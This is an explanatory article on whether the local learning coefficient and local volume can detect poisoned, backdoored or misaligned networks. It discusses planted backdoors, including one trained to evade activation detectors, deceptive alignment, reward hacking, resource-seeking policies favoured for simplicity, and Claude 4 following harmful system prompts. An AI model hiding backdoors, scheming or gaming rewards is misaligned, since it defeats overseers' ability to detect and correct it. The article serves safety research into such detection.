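None of these published cases is a clear counterexample to the claim about equal training loss, but changing an earlier example gives one. In the one-parameter model f(x) = b + (1 − b)x⁴ + b²(1 − b), both x⁴ (b = 0, λ = 1/4) and the constant 1 (b = 1, λ = 1/2) give the correct answer, 1, at x = −1 and x = 1.

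Now suppose the right answer is always 1, and 1% of inputs from the source are x = 2. A training set of 50 examples has a 61% chance of containing none of them. In that case both solutions have zero training loss and the coefficients stay at 1/4 and 1/2. But the solution with the lower coefficient predicts 16 at x = 2, where the squared error is 225, so its test loss is 2.25, while the other solution's test loss is zero.

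The example does not contradict Watanabe's theorem, because b = 0 is not a minimum of the population loss. But in practice researchers estimate the LLC from training data, and here the estimate is lower for the wrong solution. They need evidence that such cases are rare in real networks before they can rely on the claim about equal training loss.

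## Tests on poisoned networks and on changing policies

A safety diagnostic is useful if it reveals faults that don't show in a network's ordinary performance. Researchers have tested whether the LLC and related measures can do this, mostly on networks in which they had deliberately planted a fault. This lets them check the results against a known answer, but faults that arise by accident may look different.

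### Local volume

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, introduced the local volume, a measure related to the LLC, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They define a region around a trained network that contains only networks with almost the same behaviour. The local volume is the probability that randomly initialised weights fall inside this region.

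They compare two networks' behaviour by averaging the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs over a set of inputs, usually with a limit of 0.01 nats (a unit of information). A network that gives each of two answers a probability of 50% reaches the limit if those probabilities change to about 57% and 43%. A perturbed network is in the region only if every network on the straight line between it and the trained one also stays within the limit.

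Local volume is the size of a low-loss region at one fixed tolerance, while the LLC is the rate at which that region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. Making the bowl w₁² + w₂² 100 times steeper divides its low-loss area by 100 but leaves its LLC at 1.

Local volume also differs in using KL divergence. A trained network's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so local volume requires neither labelled data nor a local minimum of the loss.

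Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by choosing random directions in parameter space and measuring how far they can move along each before reaching the limit. In a network with N parameters, a direction of length r contributes in proportion to r^N. For N = 3.4 million, a direction that is 1% longer contributes about 10^14,700 times as much, so the longest direction in the sample practically determines the result. Random samples rarely include the longest directions, so the simplest version of the estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small.

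They reduce this error by favouring directions that appear flat in the gradient records of Adam, a common optimiser. It is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. But an estimate needs only about 100 sampled directions, so it takes much less compute than estimating the LLC.

### A poisoned image classifier

Scherlis and Belrose trained a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They also trained a poisoned version using a method from Huang and colleagues (2020), which adds a term to the loss that rewards bad performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network reached a low training loss but did worse than the clean one on new images.

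At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, both on held-out images and on the clean part of the training data, where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable. Scherlis and Belrose consider the training-data result the best test of local volume as a practical tool, because local volume detects poor generalisation there without any images on which the poisoned network fails. This result also matches what Huang and colleagues found in smaller networks.

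However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the clean network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the held-out and poison images diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the larger early volume to the extra term, which they say only slows learning at first, because a network that has learned less has a larger local volume. A test that treated a small volume as a warning sign would therefore have flagged the clean network for much of the run.

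The local volume of the small language model Pythia 31M fell quickly at the start of training and then smoothly as the model learned more. By the end, the estimated chance of drawing a network like it at random was one in 10^360,000,000. The poisoned classifier's volume also shrank late in training, but that network was overfitting, while the language model was improving. A falling volume therefore does not indicate a fault unless there is a suitable network to compare it with.

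The classifier experiment compared one poisoned network with one clean network. A measure unrelated to generalisation would rank a single pair correctly half the time. One pair also gives no information about false alarms, because it does not show how much local volume varies among clean networks. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of clean networks cause a false alarm, a researcher would have to test at least 59 clean networks and get no false alarms. Someone auditing a suspicious network also usually has no matching clean network to compare it with.

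The result is also only indirect evidence about λ. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the volume grew roughly as it would in a regular model, with an exponent of half the number of parameters. They think this is either because they used KL divergence or because the Gaussian distribution of initial weights limits how much flat directions can add. The difference between the poisoned and clean networks is therefore probably mostly in the constant in front of the power law, which the LLC does not measure.

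### Null results on misaligned models

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume could eventually help detect backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger), scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) and other unwanted behaviour. They did not test this in their paper. EleutherAI later ran two such tests, and local volume did badly in both.

The first test used POSER, a benchmark with models deliberately trained to be misaligned. An existing method adds random noise to models' internal activations and labels the model whose answers change more as misaligned. EleutherAI confirmed that this method works. With noise in the weights instead, the misaligned models changed slightly less on average than the aligned ones, and local volume distinguished the two groups poorly. The results from weight noise and activation noise still disagreed when the weight noise was restricted to the layer used for the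 activation method.

The other test was to find inputs on which a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process. EleutherAI computed a local volume for each input and expected unusual inputs to have small volumes. It also tried a second score based on how far the weights could move along a fixed set of random directions before the behaviour changed too much. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

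| Score | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 8 |
| Unusual distances along fixed directions | 0.572 | 10 |
| Unusual activations (best method) | 0.762 | 10 |

An AUROC of 0.380 means that the unusual inputs tended to have larger volumes than the normal ones. Reversing the rule would raise it to 0.620, still well below the best method's score, and choosing the direction after seeing the results would not be a fair test. EleutherAI became more pessimistic about local volume and had no plans to continue the work. It also considered negative results from its earlier study, which used local volume to examine what kinds of function different architectures favour.

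### A mouse, some cheese and a changing policy

The LLC itself has had a more encouraging test in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The reward shrinks by a fixed percentage with each step, so shorter paths earn more. In the main runs, they put the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and chose its position at random in the rest.

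They define λ as before but replace the loss with regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the policy's average reward. They also prove a version of the free-energy formula for regret, in which n is the number of episodes. Because a policy affects which episodes the learner sees, they judge one policy on another's episodes by weighting each episode by its probability under the policy being judged divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. An episode with a probability of 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second counts double.

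The first version of the proof assumed that an optimal policy earns the same reward in almost every episode. This is false in the gridworld, where a mouse that starts next to the cheese earns more than one that starts far away. A revised version credits Edmund Lau with finding an error in the original wording of an assumption.

During training, the policy usually stayed the same for long periods and then changed quickly. The table gives the average LLC estimates for 23 networks, as reported in the first version of the paper. The numbers in brackets appear to be standard deviations.

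| Stage | Policy | Estimate on all episodes | Estimate with cheese in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random | 31 (3) | 45 (6) |
| 2 | goes to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 107 (16) | 103 (34) |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 562 (40) | 246 (149) |

The estimate rose sharply at each change of policy, while regret fell. This matches the pattern in the small autoencoder, where more accurate solutions had higher coefficients. Late in the second and third stages, the estimate fell gradually although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network's representation of the same policy becoming simpler during training.

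The revised version uses slightly different training settings and reports averages of about 28, 126 and 329. The order of the stages is the same, but the last value is about 40% lower.

Weight norm followed the LLC closely in a small grokking network but not here, where it rose steadily during training without steps. Elliott and colleagues also tested whether the LLC estimate was a linear function of regret, and rejected this with a p-value of about 0.0001. The estimate therefore contains information that neither regret nor weight norm provides.

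### The same regret with different estimates

The policy in the second stage has a simple safety fault. The designer may want the mouse to look for cheese, but the mouse has learned to go to the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, this policy and the correct one both earn the maximum reward, so nobody can tell them apart by their performance on those episodes. If every training episode has the cheese in the corner, the trained networks keep going there even when the cheese is elsewhere.

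The last column of the table gives the LLC that Elliott and colleagues estimated using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. On average, the estimate more than doubled between the second and third stages, although regret on these episodes was the same. A plausible reason is that changing the weights that locate the cheese can disrupt a policy that uses its position, but not one that ignores it.

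But the estimates varied a great deal. If the figures in brackets are standard deviations and the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a network in the third stage would have a lower estimate than a separate network in the second stage in about one in six comparisons. This would almost never happen with estimates from all episodes, but regret already distinguishes the policies when all episodes are used.

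The abstract of the paper's first version presented the corner result as a sign that the LLC detects changes in the underlying algorithm. The revised version moves the result to an appendix and warns of high variance within and between runs. It reports that the change of policy is "frequently visible" as a spike in the LLC curve or a sudden change in its slope. Someone who tracks the LLC during training may therefore notice a change, but a single estimate from a finished network would often be hard to interpret.

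Equal regret also doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, because there are usually several shortest paths to the corner and two policies can choose different ones. Elliott and colleagues assigned a network to a stage if its policy was close enough to the ideal one, so the policies matched their descriptions only approximately. Some of the difference in the estimates may come from these details.

In this experiment, the faulty policy had the lower LLC and was therefore simpler. The poisoned classifier had the smaller local volume, which indicates greater complexity. A rule that flags only high complexity or only low complexity would have missed one of these faults.

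The estimates took a lot of computation for such a small task. With the settings in the revised version, one estimate used 144 million episodes, from five sampling runs of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step. Elliott and colleagues propose to apply their methods to the reinforcement learning of language models, but they have not yet tested the LLC on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its designers measure success.

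### Restricting the estimate to chosen data or components

The estimates with the cheese in the corner are an example of a data-refined LLC. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines this as the LLC of a trained network on a chosen set of data, which may differ from its training data. The paper also defines a weight-refined LLC, in which only the parameters of one component can vary. It uses these measures to study attention heads, not to detect faults.

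In the model f(x) = w₁w₂²x, suppose the correct output is always zero and the weights (w₁, w₂) are at (0, 1). If only w₁ can vary, the loss behaves like w₁² and the weight-refined coefficient is 1/2. If only w₂ can vary, the function stays zero, so the low-loss region does not shrink as the loss threshold falls, and the coefficient is 0. All the complexity at this solution therefore comes from w₁. Researchers could use an unexpectedly high coefficient in one component to decide where to look for a hidden function, but not to learn what the function does.

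The data-refined LLC is difficult to use for finding faults because, like the ordinary LLC, it requires a local minimum, in this case of the loss on the chosen data. The gridworld meets this condition because both policies are optimal when the cheese is in the corner. But a poisoned network does badly on its poison images, and small changes to its weights can probably improve its answers there. Local volume avoids this problem by comparing a perturbed network's outputs with those of the original network.

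The choice of data also matters in emergent misalignment, where a language model learns a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, measuring how performance changes as the weights move along each fine-tuning direction. The models' low-loss regions were similarly wide on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and differed only on safety data.

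This experiment examined one direction for each model and did not estimate the LLC, but it shows that a geometric measurement on general-knowledge questions can miss a serious fault. Measuring the landscape on safety data can reveal the fault, but researchers who have suitable safety questions can also simply read the model's answers.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, varied the learning schedule on a narrow fine-tuning task to reach other local minima, but found no strong runs with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If such alternatives are rare, there are few solutions of equal loss that the LLC could help distinguish. They did not estimate the LLC, but they found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

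### Backdoors in images and language models

The best detection results with the LLC's sampling method come from a technique that does not use λ. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) look for inputs that activate a backdoor. They use SGLD to make small random changes to a network's weights, record how the loss on each input shifts, and compare these shifts in loss with those for a set of trusted inputs. Since the right answers for new inputs are unknown, they measure the loss against the answer the network gave before its weights were changed.

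Suppose two normal pictures of aeroplanes have the losses w₁² and 2w₁², while a picture with a backdoor trigger has the loss w₂². The LLC for each picture alone is 1/2, so it cannot distinguish them. But if the sampler changes w₁ and w₂ independently, the losses on the normal pictures rise and fall together, while the loss on the triggered picture is uncorrelated with either. Averaging the rise in loss over the samples discards this information.

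Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They scored each defence by how much it reduced the attack's success rate and how much it lowered normal accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, a defence that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers normal accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.93.

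When 5% of the training data contained the backdoor, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. With only 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. For methods that score each input, they chose the cutoff that produced the best result, which nobody would know in advance in real use.

They also tested language models that answered with a hostile phrase when a trigger was present. In one experiment, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best competing method. In another, they trained the model to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine activations. The method's AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.910 for the best competing method.

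These results contrast with EleutherAI's failure to find unusual inputs using local volume, although the two studies used different tasks. Both studies perturb the weights, but Keenan and colleagues also track which inputs respond together. Their method needs more compute than methods based on activations, as well as a set of inputs that the network is known to process normally. Because it tests one input at a time, it can flag a trigger when someone uses it, but it cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

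## Whether a low coefficient is evidence of safety

Researchers who want to use the learning coefficient λ for safety hope that changes in λ and related measurements will reveal changes inside a network that ordinary tests miss. They do not treat a low value as a good sign, and some argue that training can favour a misaligned solution because it is simple.

### From training data to behaviour

Developers align language models by fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that these methods all work by changing what the network learns from. The data shape the network's internal structure, and that structure determines what it does in new situations. Developers choose the data and test the behaviour, but they understand little of what happens in between. Two networks can pass the same tests with different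 internal structures, so the researchers conclude that testing is not enough to establish that a widely used system is safe.

Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) gives deceptive alignment as the classic example, in which a network behaves as an aligned one would during training and misbehaves after release. His proposal rests on the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss landscape reflects the algorithm a network has learned. If so, two networks with the same outputs might still react differently when researchers perturb their weights. Hoogland presented this only as a possibility in *Embryology of AI*, a joint interview with Murfet on The Cognitive Revolution.

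The main evidence that λ reveals hidden changes comes from the small language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages. Timaeus, in a review of its work in 2024, writes that the LLC can reveal the boundaries between stages "even when they are hidden from the loss". Murfet was more guarded when he spoke to Filan. He agreed that the loss curve shows faint traces of the stages, but said that trying to find them from the loss alone would be guesswork.

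The learning coefficient does not measure how robust a particular structure in a network is, and Murfet told Filan that researchers would need to develop other quantities for this. His larger aim is to learn which structures would survive a change in the network's inputs. A network may learn arithmetic deeply, for example, because arithmetic explains a great many observations. Safety training may add shallower patterns that the network loses first when conditions change. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence that further training can easily undo current safety fine-tuning. Murfet found it hard to say how his work would help alignment.

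A job advertisement from Timaeus lists more immediate uses for refined LLCs, which restrict the estimate to chosen data or components. These uses include measuring how easily someone could reverse a model's safety fine-tuning, how susceptible it is to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards), and whether it contains a backdoor. Timaeus also planned to study with the UK's AI Security Institute whether the theory can be used to distinguish memorised answers from real generalisation in evaluations. These are research plans, and Timaeus says in a review that its results in small models do not establish that the methods will work at the largest scale or make AI safer.

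Hoogland uses the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error may be enough for safety, as it has been for making AI systems capable. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The theory of heat that explained how engines work came decades later. The comparison supports research into theory, but it also shows that engineers had useful safety measures without one. Even if AI safety needs a theory, that doesn't show that λ is the right quantity to measure.

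### How a misaligned solution can win by being simpler

One argument for finding low complexity reassuring is that a network that secretly plans to take power needs structure for the plan on top of all the structure for its ordinary task, so a preference for simple solutions should remove the plan. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Murfet said that most people in AI safety share this intuition. He thought it might be reasonable but warned against placing much confidence in it, because it has no precise mathematical basis.

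The argument assumes that the network's ordinary task is the one its designers intended. Murfet's counterexample is the Windrush scandal in Britain. The state had let people from the Caribbean settle without papers, but later required documents that many of them did not have. Officials applied this simple rule and deported some of the people the state had admitted. Murfet worries that a network could likewise learn a simplified version of what its training data specify, which he said "could be quite dangerous".

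Elliott and colleagues turn this concern into an inequality. Suppose the best policy is safe, and another policy has a regret higher by δG and a learning coefficient lower by δλ. Let C be n/log n, where n is the number of episodes. By the same free-energy trade-off as for loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the worse policy when

δλ > C·δG

For n = 10,000, log n is 9.21 and C is 1,086. If the worse policy earns 0.02 less reward, it is preferred only if its λ is lower by about 22. In the mouse-and-cheese gridworld, the revised paper's average estimates of λ were 126 for the policy that goes to the corner and 329 for the one that goes to the cheese, a difference of 203. The table shows how much regret a difference of that size could outweigh, given that the largest possible reward in an episode is 1.

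| Episodes n | C | δλ needed when δG = 0.02 | Largest δG that δλ = 203 outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145 | 2.9 | any |
| 10,000 | 1,086 | 22 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 8,686 | 174 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 72,382 | 1,448 | 0.0028 |

More experience favours the better policy only if that policy earns more reward. When the two policies earn the same reward (δG = 0), as in episodes where the cheese is always in the corner, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler one however large n becomes.

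Elliott and colleagues point out that their main training run would have produced a misaligned mouse if they had stopped it after about 2,000 steps, when the mouse still went to the corner.

The numbers in the table depend on the units of reward, which is not a problem when the loss is a log-probability. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten leaves ordinary policy-gradient training unchanged. But δG becomes ten times as large while λ stays the same, so the difference in λ needed at n = 10,000 rises from 22 to 217. The inequality therefore shows that a simpler, worse policy can win, but predicting when this will happen in a real training run would require a rule, not yet available, for converting reward and training time into the units of the formula. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between their Bayesian learner and gradient descent is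 an open question.

They suggest that the same mechanism may affect language models. A reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, may learn that longer answers are better instead of learning what makes an answer good. The language model trained with it then exploits this simpler rule.

Their other example concerns an agent trained in many environments. Acquiring resources helps with many tasks, so a single policy of acquiring them may be simpler than a separate policy for each task. Suppose the separate policies together have λ = 1,000 and the general one has λ = 200. At n = 100,000, the general policy can be favoured even if it earns 0.09 less reward. Nobody has measured such values, so this only illustrates the argument.

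Murfet suggested to Filan, in what he called speculation, that an agent whose training favours low λ, and so robustness to errors, might prefer to make its surroundings safe for its own mistakes.

None of these arguments shows that simple solutions are usually misaligned. The inequality holds equally when the simpler policy is the safe one. We cannot tell from λ which case applies because, as Skalse argued, nothing in the theory connects λ to what the parameters compute.

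### Good test results and equal coefficients

The λ/n law covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it gives no reassurance that a network with a low λ will behave well on unfamiliar inputs. Hoogland accepts this limit, and said in his talk that under certain conditions the theory solves the problem of generalisation for Bayesian learners on familiar data. For other data, he proposes calculating how a network's behaviour changes when its training data change slightly, and adding higher-order corrections for larger changes.

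Such a calculation can fail when the learner switches to a different solution. Suppose a Bayesian learner has 10,000 examples and two solutions with equal loss, and the simpler one has a λ lower by 2. The odds in favour of the simpler solution are 10,000² to 1, or 100 million to 1. If 1% of the examples are replaced with new ones on which the simpler solution has a loss higher by 1, the other solution takes practically all the posterior weight. A first-order correction, which extends the initial trend in a straight line, predicts a weight of only about one in a million for that other solution.

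Two networks can also have the same λ and behave very differently. Take the model

f(x, z) = wx + vz

where the right answer is x, and z is a signal that is always 0 in the training and test data. The loss behaves like (w − 1)² and does not depend on v, so λ is 1/2 for every value of v. With v = 0 the model ignores the signal. With v = 1,000 it adds 1,000 to its answer as soon as someone sets z to 1. The two settings have the same test loss and the same λ, and a sampler that uses these data will give the same estimate for both.

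In a large network, the weights that produce a hidden response also contribute to other outputs, so they may have some detectable effect on the loss landscape. But researchers who estimate the LLC on ordinary data may still miss the response, because that data, like ordinary tests, may not include the rare condition that triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) discusses language models that behave normally in most contexts but become misaligned when a particular trigger appears.

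### Requirements for a diagnostic

To use the LLC as a safety test, a developer would need a threshold or a baseline to compare it with, because estimates change with architecture, network width, data and sampler settings. A baseline would have to come from networks of the same design that are known to be safe, and developers of the largest models rarely have many such networks.

They would also need error rates, which the gridworld results give a rough idea of. In the revised paper, the estimates had standard deviations of 47 for the corner-seeking policy and 85 for the cheese-seeking one. If the estimates are normally distributed, the best cutoff is near 198 and misclassifies about 6% of each group. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 trained networks seek the corner. The test flags about 9 of them, but it also flags about 62 of the other 990, so only 13% of the flagged networks seek the corner. These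 conditions favour the test, because the estimates use episodes on which the two policies already earn different rewards. The estimates overlap much more on episodes with the cheese in the corner.

The test must also work on the models that people use. Timaeus reports that a few hundred samples often give consistent estimates for models with billions of parameters, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The short sampling runs and strong pull towards the trained weights used for such models also make the result depend heavily on curvature. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that developers often compress a model before release by removing weights or storing them less precisely, which tends to give up some performance for lower complexity. A test of the original model might therefore miss a simplification that compression introduces.

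The hardest requirement is that the test stays valid when developers train against it. Once a low estimate counts as a pass, developers have a reason to lower it by any available means, including some that would not change the network's behaviour. For example, rescaling the weights can lower the estimate while the function and the true λ stay the same.

Even a perfect estimator of λ would not solve this problem. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, a policy that seeks the cheese and a policy that goes to the corner both earn the maximum reward. A penalty on λ would push the network towards the policy that ignores the cheese, so it would lower λ while making the fault more likely.

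### As a pass mark, a comparison or an alarm

The evidence is against using an LLC threshold to decide whether a network is safe. The corner-seeking mouse would pass a test that accepted low values. Accepting high values instead would have favoured the poisoned image classifier, whose small local volume indicated greater complexity. A developer might find a reliable threshold for one kind of fault in one kind of network, but would first need many examples of that fault.

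Comparing two checkpoints of the same network is easier to justify, because the architecture is the same and researchers can keep the evaluation data and sampler settings fixed. They need repeated estimates to show that a difference exceeds the sampling noise, and they should check that a change in weight scale does not explain it. If the LLC has changed but the test loss has not, they have a reason to examine the network more closely.

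Such a change may still be harmless. The mouse's estimated LLC drifted down late in training while its policy hardly changed. But in the small regression transformer, results on unusual inputs worsened as the LLC fell. An unchanged LLC would not show that a model is safe either, because the model with the signal z can acquire its hidden response without any change in λ.

The most useful comparison could be between a model's LLC before and after safety fine-tuning. To test whether the LLC predicts how easily someone can reverse the fine-tuning, researchers could train many models with different safety methods, estimate each model's LLC, and measure how much further training it takes to remove the safe behaviour. The estimate would be worth using only if it predicted this better than simpler measures, such as how far the weights moved.

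An alarm during training would repeat the same comparison many times, so false alarms would accumulate. With 100 checks in a run and a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, 63% of normal runs would set off at least one alarm if the checks were independent. To limit false alarms to 5% of normal runs, the rate per check would have to be about 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 5,800 checks on normal networks with no alarms.

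Ordinary learning usually raises the LLC, so it would also set off an alarm triggered by a rising LLC. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Murfet said that nobody expects to see hundreds of clear steps in the training of a large model, so researchers would need measurements aimed at particular kinds of change. There is also no fixed sequence of stages to use as a baseline. With some settings, Elliott and colleagues' networks went from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese, without first learning to go to the corner.

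In the main gridworld runs, the last sharp rise in the LLC came when the mouse stopped going to the corner and started going to the cheese. An alarm triggered by sharp rises would have gone off as the fault disappeared. If all the training episodes had the cheese in the corner, the mouse would never make that switch, and there would be no rise to detect. Developers can use such an alarm to decide when to inspect a network, but it cannot detect a fault that the network learned early and kept.

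Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, mentions a mistake in the training of Claude 4. Anthropic accidentally left out a dataset about harmful system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's messages), and the model then followed such prompts when it should have refused. Behavioural tests revealed the problem, but Labenz hopes measurements during training could reveal such mistakes earlier. Researchers could test this by training several smaller models with the dataset and several without it, then seeing whether LLC estimates distinguish the two groups before the models' answers do.
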